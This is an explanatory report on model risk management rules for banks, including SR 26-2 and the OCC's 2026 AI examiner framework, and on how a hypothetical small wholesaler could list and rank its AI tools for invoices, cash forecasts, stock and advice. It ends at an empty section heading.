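# Model risk governance for AI decision tools used outside regulated institutions

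## What model risk is and which firms the rules cover

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. A model here is any method that uses statistics, theory or machine learning to turn data into estimates or decisions. Examples include credit scores, cash forecasts and programs that read an invoice and pick the account it belongs to. Large banks have treated model risk as a separate discipline, overseen by supervisors, since at least 2011. Many other firms now use AI for similar work, mostly through software they buy, and no supervisor reviews how they use it.

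In a well-documented case from early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office adopted a new model of value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. Part of the calculation ran through spreadsheets that staff filled by copying and pasting. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved every measured movement. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, for example, the spreadsheet gave 20% (2 divided by 10) instead of 40% (2 divided by 5). This made the portfolio look considerably safer than it was. The bank's task force described the error in January 2013, after the office had lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The error did not cause that loss by itself, but it lowered the risk figure that the bank used to check the traders' positions. Neither JPMorgan's model review group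 nor its federal examiners caught it.

### The working parts

Model risk management is the set of practices an organisation uses to find, test, monitor and limit this kind of error. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which US bank supervisors now use, the size of the risk depends on the model's complexity, the number of assumptions it needs and the quality of its data. It also depends on materiality, meaning how much of the business relies on the output (exposure) and what the output is for (purpose). Even a sound model can carry high risk if people use it for a job it was not built to do.

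For example, a hypothetical wholesaler has 25 staff and $6 million in yearly sales. An AI tool codes its 900 supplier invoices a month, worth $350,000 in total, and drafts the payments. Other tools forecast its cash for 13 weeks, suggest stock orders and answer questions about tax and contracts. The average invoice is about $390, so a single misreading does little harm. But the invoice tool handles $4.2 million a year, equal to 70% of sales, so a repeated misreading could be serious. The guidance's term for this is exposure, and the firm can calculate it with simple arithmetic.

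The practices themselves are these:

- An inventory is a list of the models or AI uses in an organisation, with the purpose, owner and limits of each. The wholesaler's would have at least four lines.
- Validation means testing and critical review of whether a model works for its intended use, normally before anyone relies on it. Checking the spreadsheet formula against a hand calculation would have been validation.
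- Ongoing monitoring means regular checks that a model in use still performs as expected. Much of it is outcomes analysis, which compares outputs with what later happened: forecast cash against the bank balance 13 weeks on. It also catches drift, a change in data or conditions that makes a once accurate model less accurate.
- Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The guidance requires all three together, and a clever junior analyst whom nobody has to listen to lacks the last.
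- Vendor control applies the same tests to bought models, even where the seller keeps the code and data secret.
- Aggregate model risk is the risk that several models fail together because they share data, assumptions, methods or suppliers. If the wholesaler's stock tool and cash forecast both read the same wrong sales file, both go wrong in the same week.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

US supervisors were writing about credit-scoring models as early as 1997. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models in general. The Federal Reserve published it as Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7, and bankers have called the whole approach "SR 11-7" ever since. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the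 text in June 2017 and aimed it at banks with at least $1 billion in assets. Later documents included a handbook booklet for examiners and a 2021 statement on the models that banks use to detect money laundering.

Guidance of this kind records what supervisors regard as good practice. It is not a statute, but a bank that expects examiners to use it has reason to treat it as more than advice. Some of the rules that banks followed were stricter than the text. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which recounts this history, also rescinded the 1997 bulletin, the handbook booklet and the 2021 statement. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

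Its definition of a model is narrower than the everyday one above. A model is now a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on statistics, economics or finance theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The 2011 definition lacked the word "complex" and included mathematical theory in that list. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, such as the sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A spreadsheet that adds up next month's bills would therefore not count, but JPMorgan's formula still would, because the spreadsheet was one step in a statistical estimate.

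The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. Generative AI produces text, code or images, as a chatbot built on a large language model does, and an agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting an entry or drafting a payment. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies explain in a footnote that these systems are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Fixed-rule programs are excluded for a different reason, which is that there is little in them to model. The agencies have not suggested that generative AI or agents are safe. The same footnote leaves each bank to work out controls for such tools under its general risk management, and it keeps older kinds of machine learning, such as fraud scores, inside the guidance. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this leaves bankers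 to sort out many of the concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. That seems a fair description of the text.

The guidance is also limited by size. The agencies expect it to matter most to banking organisations with over $30 billion in total assets, thirty times the FDIC's 2017 threshold. For smaller banks, they rely on the bank's own internal controls unless it has many complex models or does business well outside ordinary community banking. The $30 billion threshold is not a strict cutoff. The OCC tells community banks that the guidance applies to all of them, subject to the limits in the text, although those limits exclude most of them.

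The sentence in SR 26-2 that drew most attention from banks concerns enforcement: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner could not fault a bank over the $30 billion mark for departing from the guidance, even if the bank kept no inventory at all. Under a footnote to that sentence, supervisors may still act on a violation of law, or on an "unsafe or unsound" practice that stems from poor management of model risk.

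How much that footnote preserves depends on the meaning of "unsafe or unsound", which two of the three agencies changed four months later. No regulation had defined the phrase before then, according to the law firm Cooley in *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs*. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised a joint rule that defines it, and the rule took effect on 2 November. *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances or created a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, or be likely to do either if it continues. The rule also sets a stricter standard for "matters requiring attention", the written criticisms with which examiners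 tell a bank to fix something. Cooley reads it as requiring examiners to prioritise material financial risks over faults in policies and processes.

A missing validation report is, on its face, a process failure. An examiner who wants to act on one at a bank supervised by the OCC or the FDIC would now probably have to link it to money the bank has lost or stands to lose. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule that set this higher bar. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the bar, arguing that it could obstruct the oversight that growing AI risks require, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

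### The gap for generative AI, and the OCC's examiner framework

When the agencies left generative AI and agents out in April, they promised to ask the public about them. The OCC said it would issue a request for information on model risk management, and on banks' use of AI in particular, "in the near future". Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* notes that an OCC risk report repeated the phrase. The request does not seem to have come out. No matching title appears in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, or in its *2026 news releases* (2026), which runs to 4 December. Titles alone are thin evidence, but both lists include the agencies' joint proposal on third-party risk under September, and a joint request on AI should appear in the same way.

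By June 2026 federal regulators had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group of the state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for state examiners, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. On 4 November the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI.

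The OCC uses "super intelligence" in the title for whatever US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. It cites an executive order published in October 2026 for the change of name. The term therefore covers even an invoice reader, whereas in most writing on AI, superintelligence means a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. This report uses "AI" for what the OCC calls super intelligence.

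The OCC's framework has sixteen components under six "pillars". The right-hand column below draws on those components and on the summary in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | What a bank might have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | A record of its job, the data it can reach and the points where a person must step in |
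| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | A rating for each use, set before launch and again after a material change |
| Control | What stops unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human approval before an action, or live monitoring by someone able to intervene; data and security controls |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | A named owner, an inventory, thresholds that trigger a report upwards |
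| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | A tested way to suspend the system, and a fallback |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | Test results, records, vendor reviews, internal audit |

Most of the older discipline is still here, but it is organised differently. Model risk management is now one of sixteen components and falls under Control, while testing, vendor risk and independent challenge fall under Assurance. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's reasons for adapting the old principles to these systems are that the same input can produce different outputs on different days and that the supplier may update the model continuously, so the model a bank runs in June may differ from the one it tested in March.

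The framework's approach to ranking risk departs from SR 26-2 more sharply than its change of vocabulary does. The OCC suggests that a bank may rank its uses of AI by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee the system. The ranking need not depend on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. SR 26-2's definition of a model begins with complex mathematics, so it excludes the simple agent, but the framework gives an examiner a way to ask about it.

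The framework has very little legal weight. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves by it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and it contains no enforceable standards. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and they should fit the examination to the bank's size and to what is at stake in each use. The text uses "may" and "could" often, and the OCC plans to revise it regularly. Still, Morrison Foerster advises clients that it gives insight into what examiners may consider, so a bank's risk officer has good reason to read it. It will probably affect banks through the questions examiners ask, such as who can switch an AI agent off, because banks will need to answer them.

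### Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its approach in Supervisory Statement SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and the limits or adjustments that a bank applies when a model falls short. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative as well as numerical outputs, so a system is not excluded merely because it produces a written judgement. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The statement applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their own capital requirements with internal models. Unlike the American test, this one depends on what a firm uses models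 for, and asset size matters only indirectly.

Canada's rules have the broadest scope. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers, in proportion to their size and risk. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods.

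An AI assistant that drafts credit memos could therefore count as a model in Toronto, and arguably in London. In New York it would fall outside the model guidance and come up only if an examiner asked about it. The American text is the most recent of the three and the narrowest on AI. It is hard to tell from the documents whether that makes American banks less careful, because they still have a general duty to operate safely, and a large bank operating in all three countries may find it easier to run one system for everything.

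### Firms with no examiner

All three regimes cover only the financial sector. A US bank with $5 billion in assets is below the threshold for SR 26-2, but it still has an examiner, who may ask about its AI at the next visit. The wholesaler has no examiner. It is subject to general law, such as contract, tax and employment law, and if a tool's mistake breaks one of those laws, the firm will hear about it afterwards from a supplier or a tax office. Nobody checks beforehand whether it has a list of its tools or has ever compared a forecast with the result. The same is true of a dental practice or a building contractor. The bank guidance was also not written for a firm this small, as its $30 billion threshold equals 5,000 years of the wholesaler's sales.

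Suppose the owner tried to apply the US bank model guidance anyway. The cash forecast would count as a model if it uses statistics on past receipts, but not if it only adds up the invoices that are due. The stock tool would count if it estimates demand statistically, but not if it follows a fixed rule to reorder at ten units. The guidance excludes the assistant that answers tax and contract questions because it is generative AI. It also excludes the invoice tool, which is an agent because it drafts payments, even though that tool affects more of the firm's money than any other on the list. Small firms are most likely to have AI in the form of chatbots and agents inside bought software, and the guidance offers no direct help with either.

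## How small firms use AI for finance and operations

The example wholesaler buys goods from suppliers and sells them to shops. A bookkeeper handles its invoices and payments, a buyer orders the stock, and the owner makes the larger decisions. Its accounting software includes the AI invoice tool and cash forecast, and its inventory software includes the AI stock tool. The only AI tool it pays for separately is the chatbot that answers tax and contract questions, which costs about $30 a month.

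Small firms can also get AI tools that check invoices against orders, suggest prices or look for a loan. These are the main uses in finance and operations:

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding transactions | An invoice or bank entry, and how staff coded earlier ones | An account and a tax code | The bookkeeper approves it, or the software posts it |
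| Matching invoices | The invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record | A match or a warning, sometimes with a draft payment | The bookkeeper releases or holds the payment |
| Forecasting cash | The bank balance, unpaid invoices, bills and past payment dates | An expected balance for each week | The owner delays spending or borrows |
| Forecasting demand and ordering stock | Past sales, stock levels and delivery times | Expected sales and a suggested order | The buyer places or changes the order |
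| Setting prices | Costs, past sales, sometimes competitors' prices | A suggested price | The owner, or an online shop's own software |
| Finding finance | Accounts, bank records and the amount needed | A list of lenders or a draft application | The owner applies and the lender decides |
| Asking about tax or contracts | A typed question, sometimes with the document | A written answer | Whoever asked |

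In a small firm, the person who acts on the output is often the only person who sees it.

### Invoices and payments

Coding a transaction means choosing the account it belongs to, such as packaging or freight. The software reads the supplier, date, amount and description from the invoice, compares them with invoices that staff coded earlier, and proposes the most likely account. Many programs also use the entries a bookkeeper approves as examples for coding later invoices. If a wholesaler's bookkeeper approves a $390 shelf repair as goods for resale, the software will tend to code that supplier's next repair bill the same way. Each error is small, but together they make the profit margin on goods look lower than it is, and they may carry through to the tax return.

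Matching compares the invoice with what the firm ordered and what it received. Suppose the wholesaler orders 100 cases at $12, receives 90 and gets a bill for 100. A correct match holds the payment because the bill is $120 too high. Firms often let small differences through to save time. If the wholesaler allows differences of up to 2%, suppliers could overcharge it by about $7,000 a month on $350,000 of invoices without setting off a warning.

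Once an invoice passes, the wholesaler's tool drafts the payment and the bookkeeper releases it. Agents like this are still rare in small firms. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), a survey for the OECD, found that only 3.6% of the firms that used AI used agents. The firms with agents used them mainly for tasks with several steps, such as managing bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns.

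### Forecasts, orders and prices

A cash forecast starts from today's bank balance, adds the receipts expected each week and subtracts the payments due. The payments are fairly easy to list. It is harder to predict when customers will pay, so the tool estimates this using statistics on their past behaviour. The wholesaler sells about $16,400 of goods a day, so if customers take ten days longer to pay than the tool expects, the bank balance ends up about $164,000 below the forecast, a gap equal to nearly half a month's supplier invoices. Owners seem keen to hand over more of this work. According to Reimagine Main Street's *Small Business AI Survey* (2025), most of those who already use AI want agents that forecast cash flow and help them decide where to put their resources.

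A stock tool forecasts demand for each product and turns the forecast into an order. A common rule is to reorder when stock falls to the amount the firm expects to sell before the next delivery, plus a reserve. If a product sells 40 cases a week, delivery takes three weeks and the reserve is 30 cases, the reorder point is 150. Suppose one customer then buys an extra 200 cases. If the tool averages sales over ten weeks, its forecast rises to 60 cases a week and the reorder point rises to 210. The firm's buyer may know that the customer was stocking up for a single event, but the sales file doesn't record the reason.

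Demand forecasting is the most common use among firms that have AI built or adapted for them. In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 39% of those firms used AI for forecasting demand. Only about 5% of AI users had customised tools, so the figure probably comes from a few dozen firms. An American firm quoted in *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) uses AI to improve "planning inventory and purchasing levels".

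The wholesaler sets its own prices. If it used a pricing tool that set every price 1% too low, it would give up $60,000 a year, unless the lower prices brought in more sales. Little evidence exists on how many small firms use AI to set prices. Intuit QuickBooks' *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) quotes the founder of a merchandise company who credits AI with helping to streamline her pricing, but she is one of three active AI users Intuit chose as examples.

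### Finance and advice

An owner looking for a loan can give a chatbot or a loan-matching site the firm's accounts and ask it to compare lenders. A bad comparison could be expensive, and owners already find borrowing costs hard to judge. In the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), 60% of firms that borrowed from online lenders said the loan had cost more than they expected. If the lender is a large bank, the bank guidance probably covers the model that decides on the application, but it does not cover the tool that sent the owner to that lender.

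The answer to a tax or contract question often depends on facts that the employee leaves out. US states differ on whether a delivery charge is taxable, for instance, so an answer that is right in one state can be wrong in another. The firms that Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues quote disagree about the quality of the answers. One prefers AI to a search engine because "the answers are better and easier to understand". Another warns that the information is "frequently incorrect" and needs confirming every time. Most owners seem to avoid asking AI legal questions. Only 15% of the American AI users in Intuit's surveys used it to help with legal work, the lowest share for any task.

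### AI inside software already in use

Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco read more than 8,500 answers to an open question from late 2024 that asked small businesses, including people working alone, whether they used or planned to use AI, and for what. About 40% used it or planned to. The percentage is rough because the researchers could not reliably separate users from planners and left about a tenth of the answers unclassified.

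The answers are more useful for showing how firms come to have AI. One respondent complained that the firm's bookkeeping software inserts AI into the desktop program and that "the user is unable to disable the feature". Another firm used only the AI tools "forced upon us by clients or the software we already need". A news business had noticed that many of its programs already contained AI and expected that more would. Some respondents wrote "not really" and then described what they used, such as automatic suggestions in marketing material. Owners like these could easily answer "no" to a survey that asks only whether they use AI.

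NFIB's *Small Business and Technology* (2025), a survey by an American association of small-business owners, found that 57% of 108 employers using AI had introduced it on purpose, while 44% said it had become part of products they already used. With so few firms, either figure could be off by about nine percentage points even if the sample was random, but the share that never chose AI is still clearly large.

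Bookkeeping shows the same pattern. In Intuit's January 2026 survey, it was among the top three tasks for American AI users, at 35%. Intuit thinks this likely reflects AI built into the tools that firms use every day. The company makes QuickBooks, an accounting program with AI features, so it is well placed to know, but it also has a commercial reason to present the change as welcome.

Buying a new tool requires a decision, and a bank would normally test the tool at that point. If the wholesaler's invoice tool appeared in a routine update, nobody at the firm decided to buy it. The bookkeeper may have started to accept its suggestions because they were usually right.

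### Why adoption figures differ

Estimates of the share of small American firms that use AI range from 12% to 77%. Intuit published both figures, the lower from payment records and the higher from a survey. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) also uses payment records, from the bank's own business customers. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) reports a survey of firms in a programme that Goldman runs.

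| Source | Rate | What counts as use | Firms counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuit, survey, January 2026 | 77% | Any AI tool at least monthly, including free tools and built-in features | 2,222 firms with up to 100 employees |
| Goldman Sachs, early 2026 | 76% | Current use | Firms in Goldman's own programme |
| Federal Reserve Banks, autumn 2025 | 46% | Use for work by the firm or any employee, including built-in features | 5,248 employers with up to 499 employees |
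| NFIB, 2025 | 24% | Current use for any business activity | 514 employers |
| JPMorganChase, end of 2025 | 17.7% | Having ever paid for an AI service | 4.6 million business customers |
| Intuit, payments, 2021–2025 | 12% | Having ever paid for a separate AI tool from another company | 4.3 million users of Intuit products |

Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. Payment records do not depend on an owner's memory, but they leave out free tools and built-in features. JPMorganChase would count the wholesaler as an AI adopter because it pays for a chatbot, at a price close to the $28 a month that the median paying firm spent in 2025. If the owner had chosen a free chatbot, the bank would not count the firm, even though its invoice tool would still handle every supplier invoice. The bank's 17.7% also includes people who work alone, and the share among firms with employees was 26.1%.

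Adoption estimates also differ because they cover different firms. Intuit pays its survey respondents and recruits some from its own customers, who already use software that includes AI. Firms that join a bank's business programme are probably more ambitious than average. JPMorganChase, which sells accounts and loans to small firms, has less to gain from a high adoption figure than a software company does, but its data cover only firms that bank with it. Survey dates explain some of the remaining difference, since regular use in Intuit's American surveys rose from 48% to 77% in eighteen months.

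The Federal Reserve Banks' figure of 46% is probably the best guide for a firm like the wholesaler, because it covers only employers and the definition shown to respondents included features of software they already had. But the figure comes from a convenience sample. The researchers reached the 6,525 employers in the full survey through partner organisations and email lists instead of drawing them at random. They then weighted the answers to match US small firms by size, age, industry, location and the owner's race and gender, but this weighting cannot correct for an owner's interest in technology. The AI questions were also optional and came at the end, so owners with little to say about AI may have skipped them.

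About half of the AI users in that survey were only experimenting, and 7% had fully integrated AI into the business. Writing or marketing was the most common use, at 83%. AI was used for planning or analysis by 51% of users and for administration by 38%, or about 23% and 17% of all the employers. The questionnaire for the Federal Reserve Banks' *2025 Small Business Credit Survey* (2025) combines forecasting with research and business strategy under "planning or analysis", and accounting with human resources and legal work under "administrative". The answers therefore cannot show how many firms forecast cash or code invoices with AI. The questionnaire also did not include pricing or the search for finance as options.

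The two surveys differ more on bookkeeping than on overall AI use. NFIB reports 4% for accounting, and Intuit reports 35%. NFIB let owners choose several tasks, but its percentages add up to 100, so they are probably shares of all answers and understate the share of firms. Its question about AI use also gave writing and design tools such as ChatGPT, Grammarly and Canva as examples, so some owners might not have thought of their bookkeeping software. Intuit's sample leans towards people who use accounting software, which would raise its figure. The true figure is probably between the two, but it can't be determined from either survey.

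Surveys elsewhere differ just as much. Bianchini and colleagues found that 61% of 2,018 firms in twelve OECD countries used AI, while the share of small firms in official statistics for 2025 was 17%. Amazon, Rakuten, the accounting software company Sage and other digital businesses sent the questionnaire to firms on their platforms, so every respondent already worked online. Japanese firms gave 1,376 of the responses and American firms 23, but each country counts equally in the averages, so an American firm has about sixty times the weight of a Japanese one. The OECD researchers say the sample is not representative. Their more useful finding may be that 76% of the AI users were "novices", which they define as firms that rely on simple off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks.

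A 2025 survey of 3,500 British businesses, which Technopolis helped to run for the government, found that 16% used AI. The Bennett School (2026), using a different survey, puts the figure at 26% for firms with fewer than 50 staff. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) puts it at 41%, but only among businesses that handle digitised data.

### Policies, checks and losses

Far fewer surveys cover how firms control AI once they have it. The best evidence on small firms comes from the OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, a representative survey of over 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries in late 2024. Of these firms, 31% used generative AI. At most a third of those users were training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into the legal issues. Only 2% of all the firms prohibited it, so most had neither banned these tools nor written down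 how to use them. The survey did not cover the United States or older kinds of AI such as statistical forecasts.

The UK government's data survey found that 17% of businesses using AI had no policy on it. Some of the remaining 83% also lacked a formal written policy. Only 56% of large businesses had one, and the share was lower among smaller firms.

The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 84% of businesses using AI applied at least some human input or checking to its output. The figure is self-reported and covers businesses of all sizes. "Some input or checking" could mean anything from comparing every invoice with the delivery record to glancing at a marketing email before sending it. The percentage doesn't show how thorough the checks were, which matters for a firm whose AI drafts payments.

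Owners know that AI makes mistakes. Accuracy was the most common problem for firms using AI in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, cited by 46% of them, compared with 25% of firms that only planned to use it. Using AI may make owners more aware of its errors, although the two groups could differ in other ways. The question covered bias and misinformation in general, but not whether a wrong output had reached a customer, a tax return or a bank account. The questionnaire had no questions about AI policies or checking outputs.

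No survey seems to measure what small firms lose through AI errors, and this is the main gap in the evidence on them. Intuit comes closest by asking whether AI has changed revenue and costs. In January 2026, 2% of American users said it had reduced their revenue and 17% said it had raised their costs, but the higher costs could simply be subscription fees. A better questionnaire would fill only part of the gap, because owners may not know about the errors. If AI miscoded 1% of the wholesaler's invoices by value, that would be $3,500 of invoices a month, and an owner who had never checked a sample by hand could truthfully report no losses.

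## Listing AI uses and deciding how much control each needs

Banks start with an inventory, because nobody can check the output of a tool that the firm has overlooked. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the full text of SR 26-2, the US agencies describe such inventories, which include models still in development, as common industry practice. They don't prescribe which fields to include. A bank may write more about a complex model than a simple one, provided that it records enough to understand the risk of each model and of all its models together. Listing the data each model reads helps a bank understand the combined risk, because it shows which models share a file.

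A bank can draw up a first version of its inventory from records it already keeps, such as software licences and vendor contracts, and then ask each department how it uses the tools. For AI systems, the OCC's examiner framework of November 2026 describes an entry in more detail. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may record what a system is for and what it isn't for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it could take and when a person may have to review or suspend it. The inventory may then link those limits to an owner, the system's origin and the arrangements for monitoring it and working without it. The note on what a system isn't for may be the most useful line for a small firm. If the entry for a cash forecast records that the forecast leaves out tax bills, whoever reads it in a tax month knows to subtract them.

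CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) recommends that banks record every use of AI or of a model, with its purpose and the people it affects, whichever regulator's definition applies. CRA is a consultancy that sells help with inventories, so it has a reason to favour thorough ones, but the argument seems sound. Agents often contain ordinary statistical models, so a bank that listed only what SR 26-2 covers might have to list part of a product and leave out the rest. It also makes sense to list uses instead of products. The same chatbot might write advertisements and answer tax questions, and a mistake in a tax answer could do far more harm than a clumsy advertisement.

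### Ranking by materiality and by consequence

Under SR 26-2, a bank ranks its models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. The bank can often measure exposure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that a model affects. It has to use judgement to assess purpose, and the agencies generally see more risk in models that a bank uses to meet regulatory requirements or to manage its financial risks. Suppose two banks buy the same model of loan defaults. The model is material at the bank that uses it to set aside money against losses on $2 billion of loans, but not at the bank that uses it to choose which customers get a leaflet.

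A model can be material because of its exposure or its purpose, and the agencies suggest more rigorous oversight in either case. The bank also considers the model's complexity, assumptions and data. For models it judges immaterial, the bank can limit its oversight to identifying them, monitoring their performance and watching for conditions that would make them material. This is the minimum the agencies describe for any model, and a very small firm could do it.

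Banks have considerable freedom in drawing these lines. CRA, a consultancy, warns that they should be able to defend their choices, including why they call one model material and apply lighter controls to another. It adds that quantifying their exposure will take many banks significant effort, though many believe they already know where the line falls.

The OCC's factors for ranking AI put more weight on what a system can do. Morrison Foerster's list of them includes consequences, autonomy, human oversight, whether a decision can be reversed, how it affects customers and finances, and how broad the system's permissions are. A bank may also consider how sensitive the data are, how well anyone can explain the output, where the system came from and what else depends on it. The OCC suggests that uses with higher consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy and more independent validation.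 Banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't binding, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026).

The OCC gives the example of a simple agent that may be riskier than an advanced drafting model. Suppose the agent has one rule, to pay any invoice within 2% of the purchase order. It has access to the bank account and acts without asking anyone, and the firm may never recover a payment sent to the wrong place. If an advanced language model makes a mistake in an internal memo, an employee can delete the draft, provided someone reads it first.

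The two rankings differ partly because of scope. If SR 26-2 covered the payment agent, a bank could measure its exposure by the money it pays out and would probably rate it as material. But exposure and purpose alone would not distinguish a tool that drafts $350,000 of supplier payments a month from one that sends them, even though a mistake in a draft costs nothing if someone catches it before releasing the money. The two tools differ in reversibility and autonomy, so a firm that uses agents would probably do better to start with those criteria.

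### How small banks scale it down

Small banks can be used to test whether the practice works with fewer people. Most of them fall below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that even a bank above the threshold may test its models more narrowly and manage them less rigorously if its operations are simple.

In October 2025, the OCC issued a statement that freed community banks from annual model validation and let them choose how to validate their models according to their risk exposures. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* explains that examiners will not criticise a community bank solely for how often it validates. When the OCC replaced its model guidance in April 2026, it did not list this statement among the documents it rescinded.

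Dropping the annual schedule makes sense for a stable model, such as a deposit forecast that has run unchanged for three years, but it is a weaker reason to wait longer before testing an AI tool that its vendor updates every month. The OCC's newer framework addresses this by suggesting that banks reassess an AI use when it changes materially. A small bank that followed both documents would test after important changes and rely less on a fixed schedule.

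The state examiners' playbook that Pape reported on contains questions, document requests and risk tiers. CSBS (2026), the umbrella group that published it, announced it for state-licensed nonbank financial firms as well as state-chartered banks. The playbook also covers the generative AI that SR 26-2 leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). States license mortgage brokers with only a few staff, so some examiners may soon ask about AI at companies smaller than the wholesaler. But the playbook is less than three months old, and there is little evidence yet of how small institutions cope with it.

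Other bank frameworks may still be too large for a firm with 25 staff. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) describes a voluntary AI framework of 230 controls for financial firms, intended to scale down to community banks. It begins with a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI. If the wholesaler spent ten minutes on each control, one pass would take about 38 hours and cost roughly $1,500 in staff time at $40 an hour.

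Compliance Alliance, a service for banks, offers its members a ready-made log for recording AI systems and their uses, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Inventory Log*. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program Risk Assessment (Streamlined)* condenses a longer assessment for smaller, less complex banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July 2026 that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

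These documents allow small banks to do less, but they contain no evidence on whether banks that do less catch their errors in time. The main reasons for a small firm to keep a short inventory are therefore that it costs little and that the other controls need a list to work from.

### A one-page inventory for the wholesaler

The wholesaler could list its four AI uses on one page. The table ranks them mainly by how much a mistake could cost, whether the firm could undo it, and what the tool may do without human involvement.

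| Use and person responsible | What it reads | What it may do | What a mistake could cost | Limit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding invoices and drafting payments (bookkeeper) | Invoices, orders, delivery records, earlier coding | Propose accounts and draft payments | Part of $350,000 a month, which may be hard to recover | The bookkeeper releases every payment | 1, high |
| Forecasting cash for 13 weeks (owner) | Bank balance, unpaid invoices, bills, past payment dates | Show an expected balance | A cash shortage, or a loan the firm did not need | The owner checks large unpaid invoices before borrowing | 2, medium |
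| Suggesting stock orders (buyer) | Sales, stock levels, delivery times | Suggest an order | Surplus stock or lost sales | The buyer places every order | 3, medium |
| Answering tax and contract questions (owner) | Whatever an employee types | Write an answer | Little, unless someone acts on it | An accountant or lawyer confirms anything the firm files or signs | 4, low |

The invoice tool comes first because its output leads most directly to payments. It would need even more control if it could send payments itself. The cash forecast ranks above the stock tool because one wrong assumption can affect the whole balance, as with the $164,000 gap from late-paying customers. A stock error usually starts with one product, and 60 surplus cases at $12 each tie up only $720, which the firm may get back when it sells them. If the stock tool misread the sales file for every product, it could rank above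 the cash forecast.

The chatbot belongs at the bottom only while its use stays limited. If the owner starts copying its answers straight into tax returns, it belongs near the top, even though the software is the same. The firm could note beside the entry that it will rank the chatbot again if this happens, much as the agencies suggest watching for immaterial models that become material.

SR 26-2 would produce a different order, which the wholesaler has no reason to adopt. The invoice tool and the chatbot would be out of scope, and the cash forecast would probably come first because its purpose is to manage financial risk.

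### When a check pays

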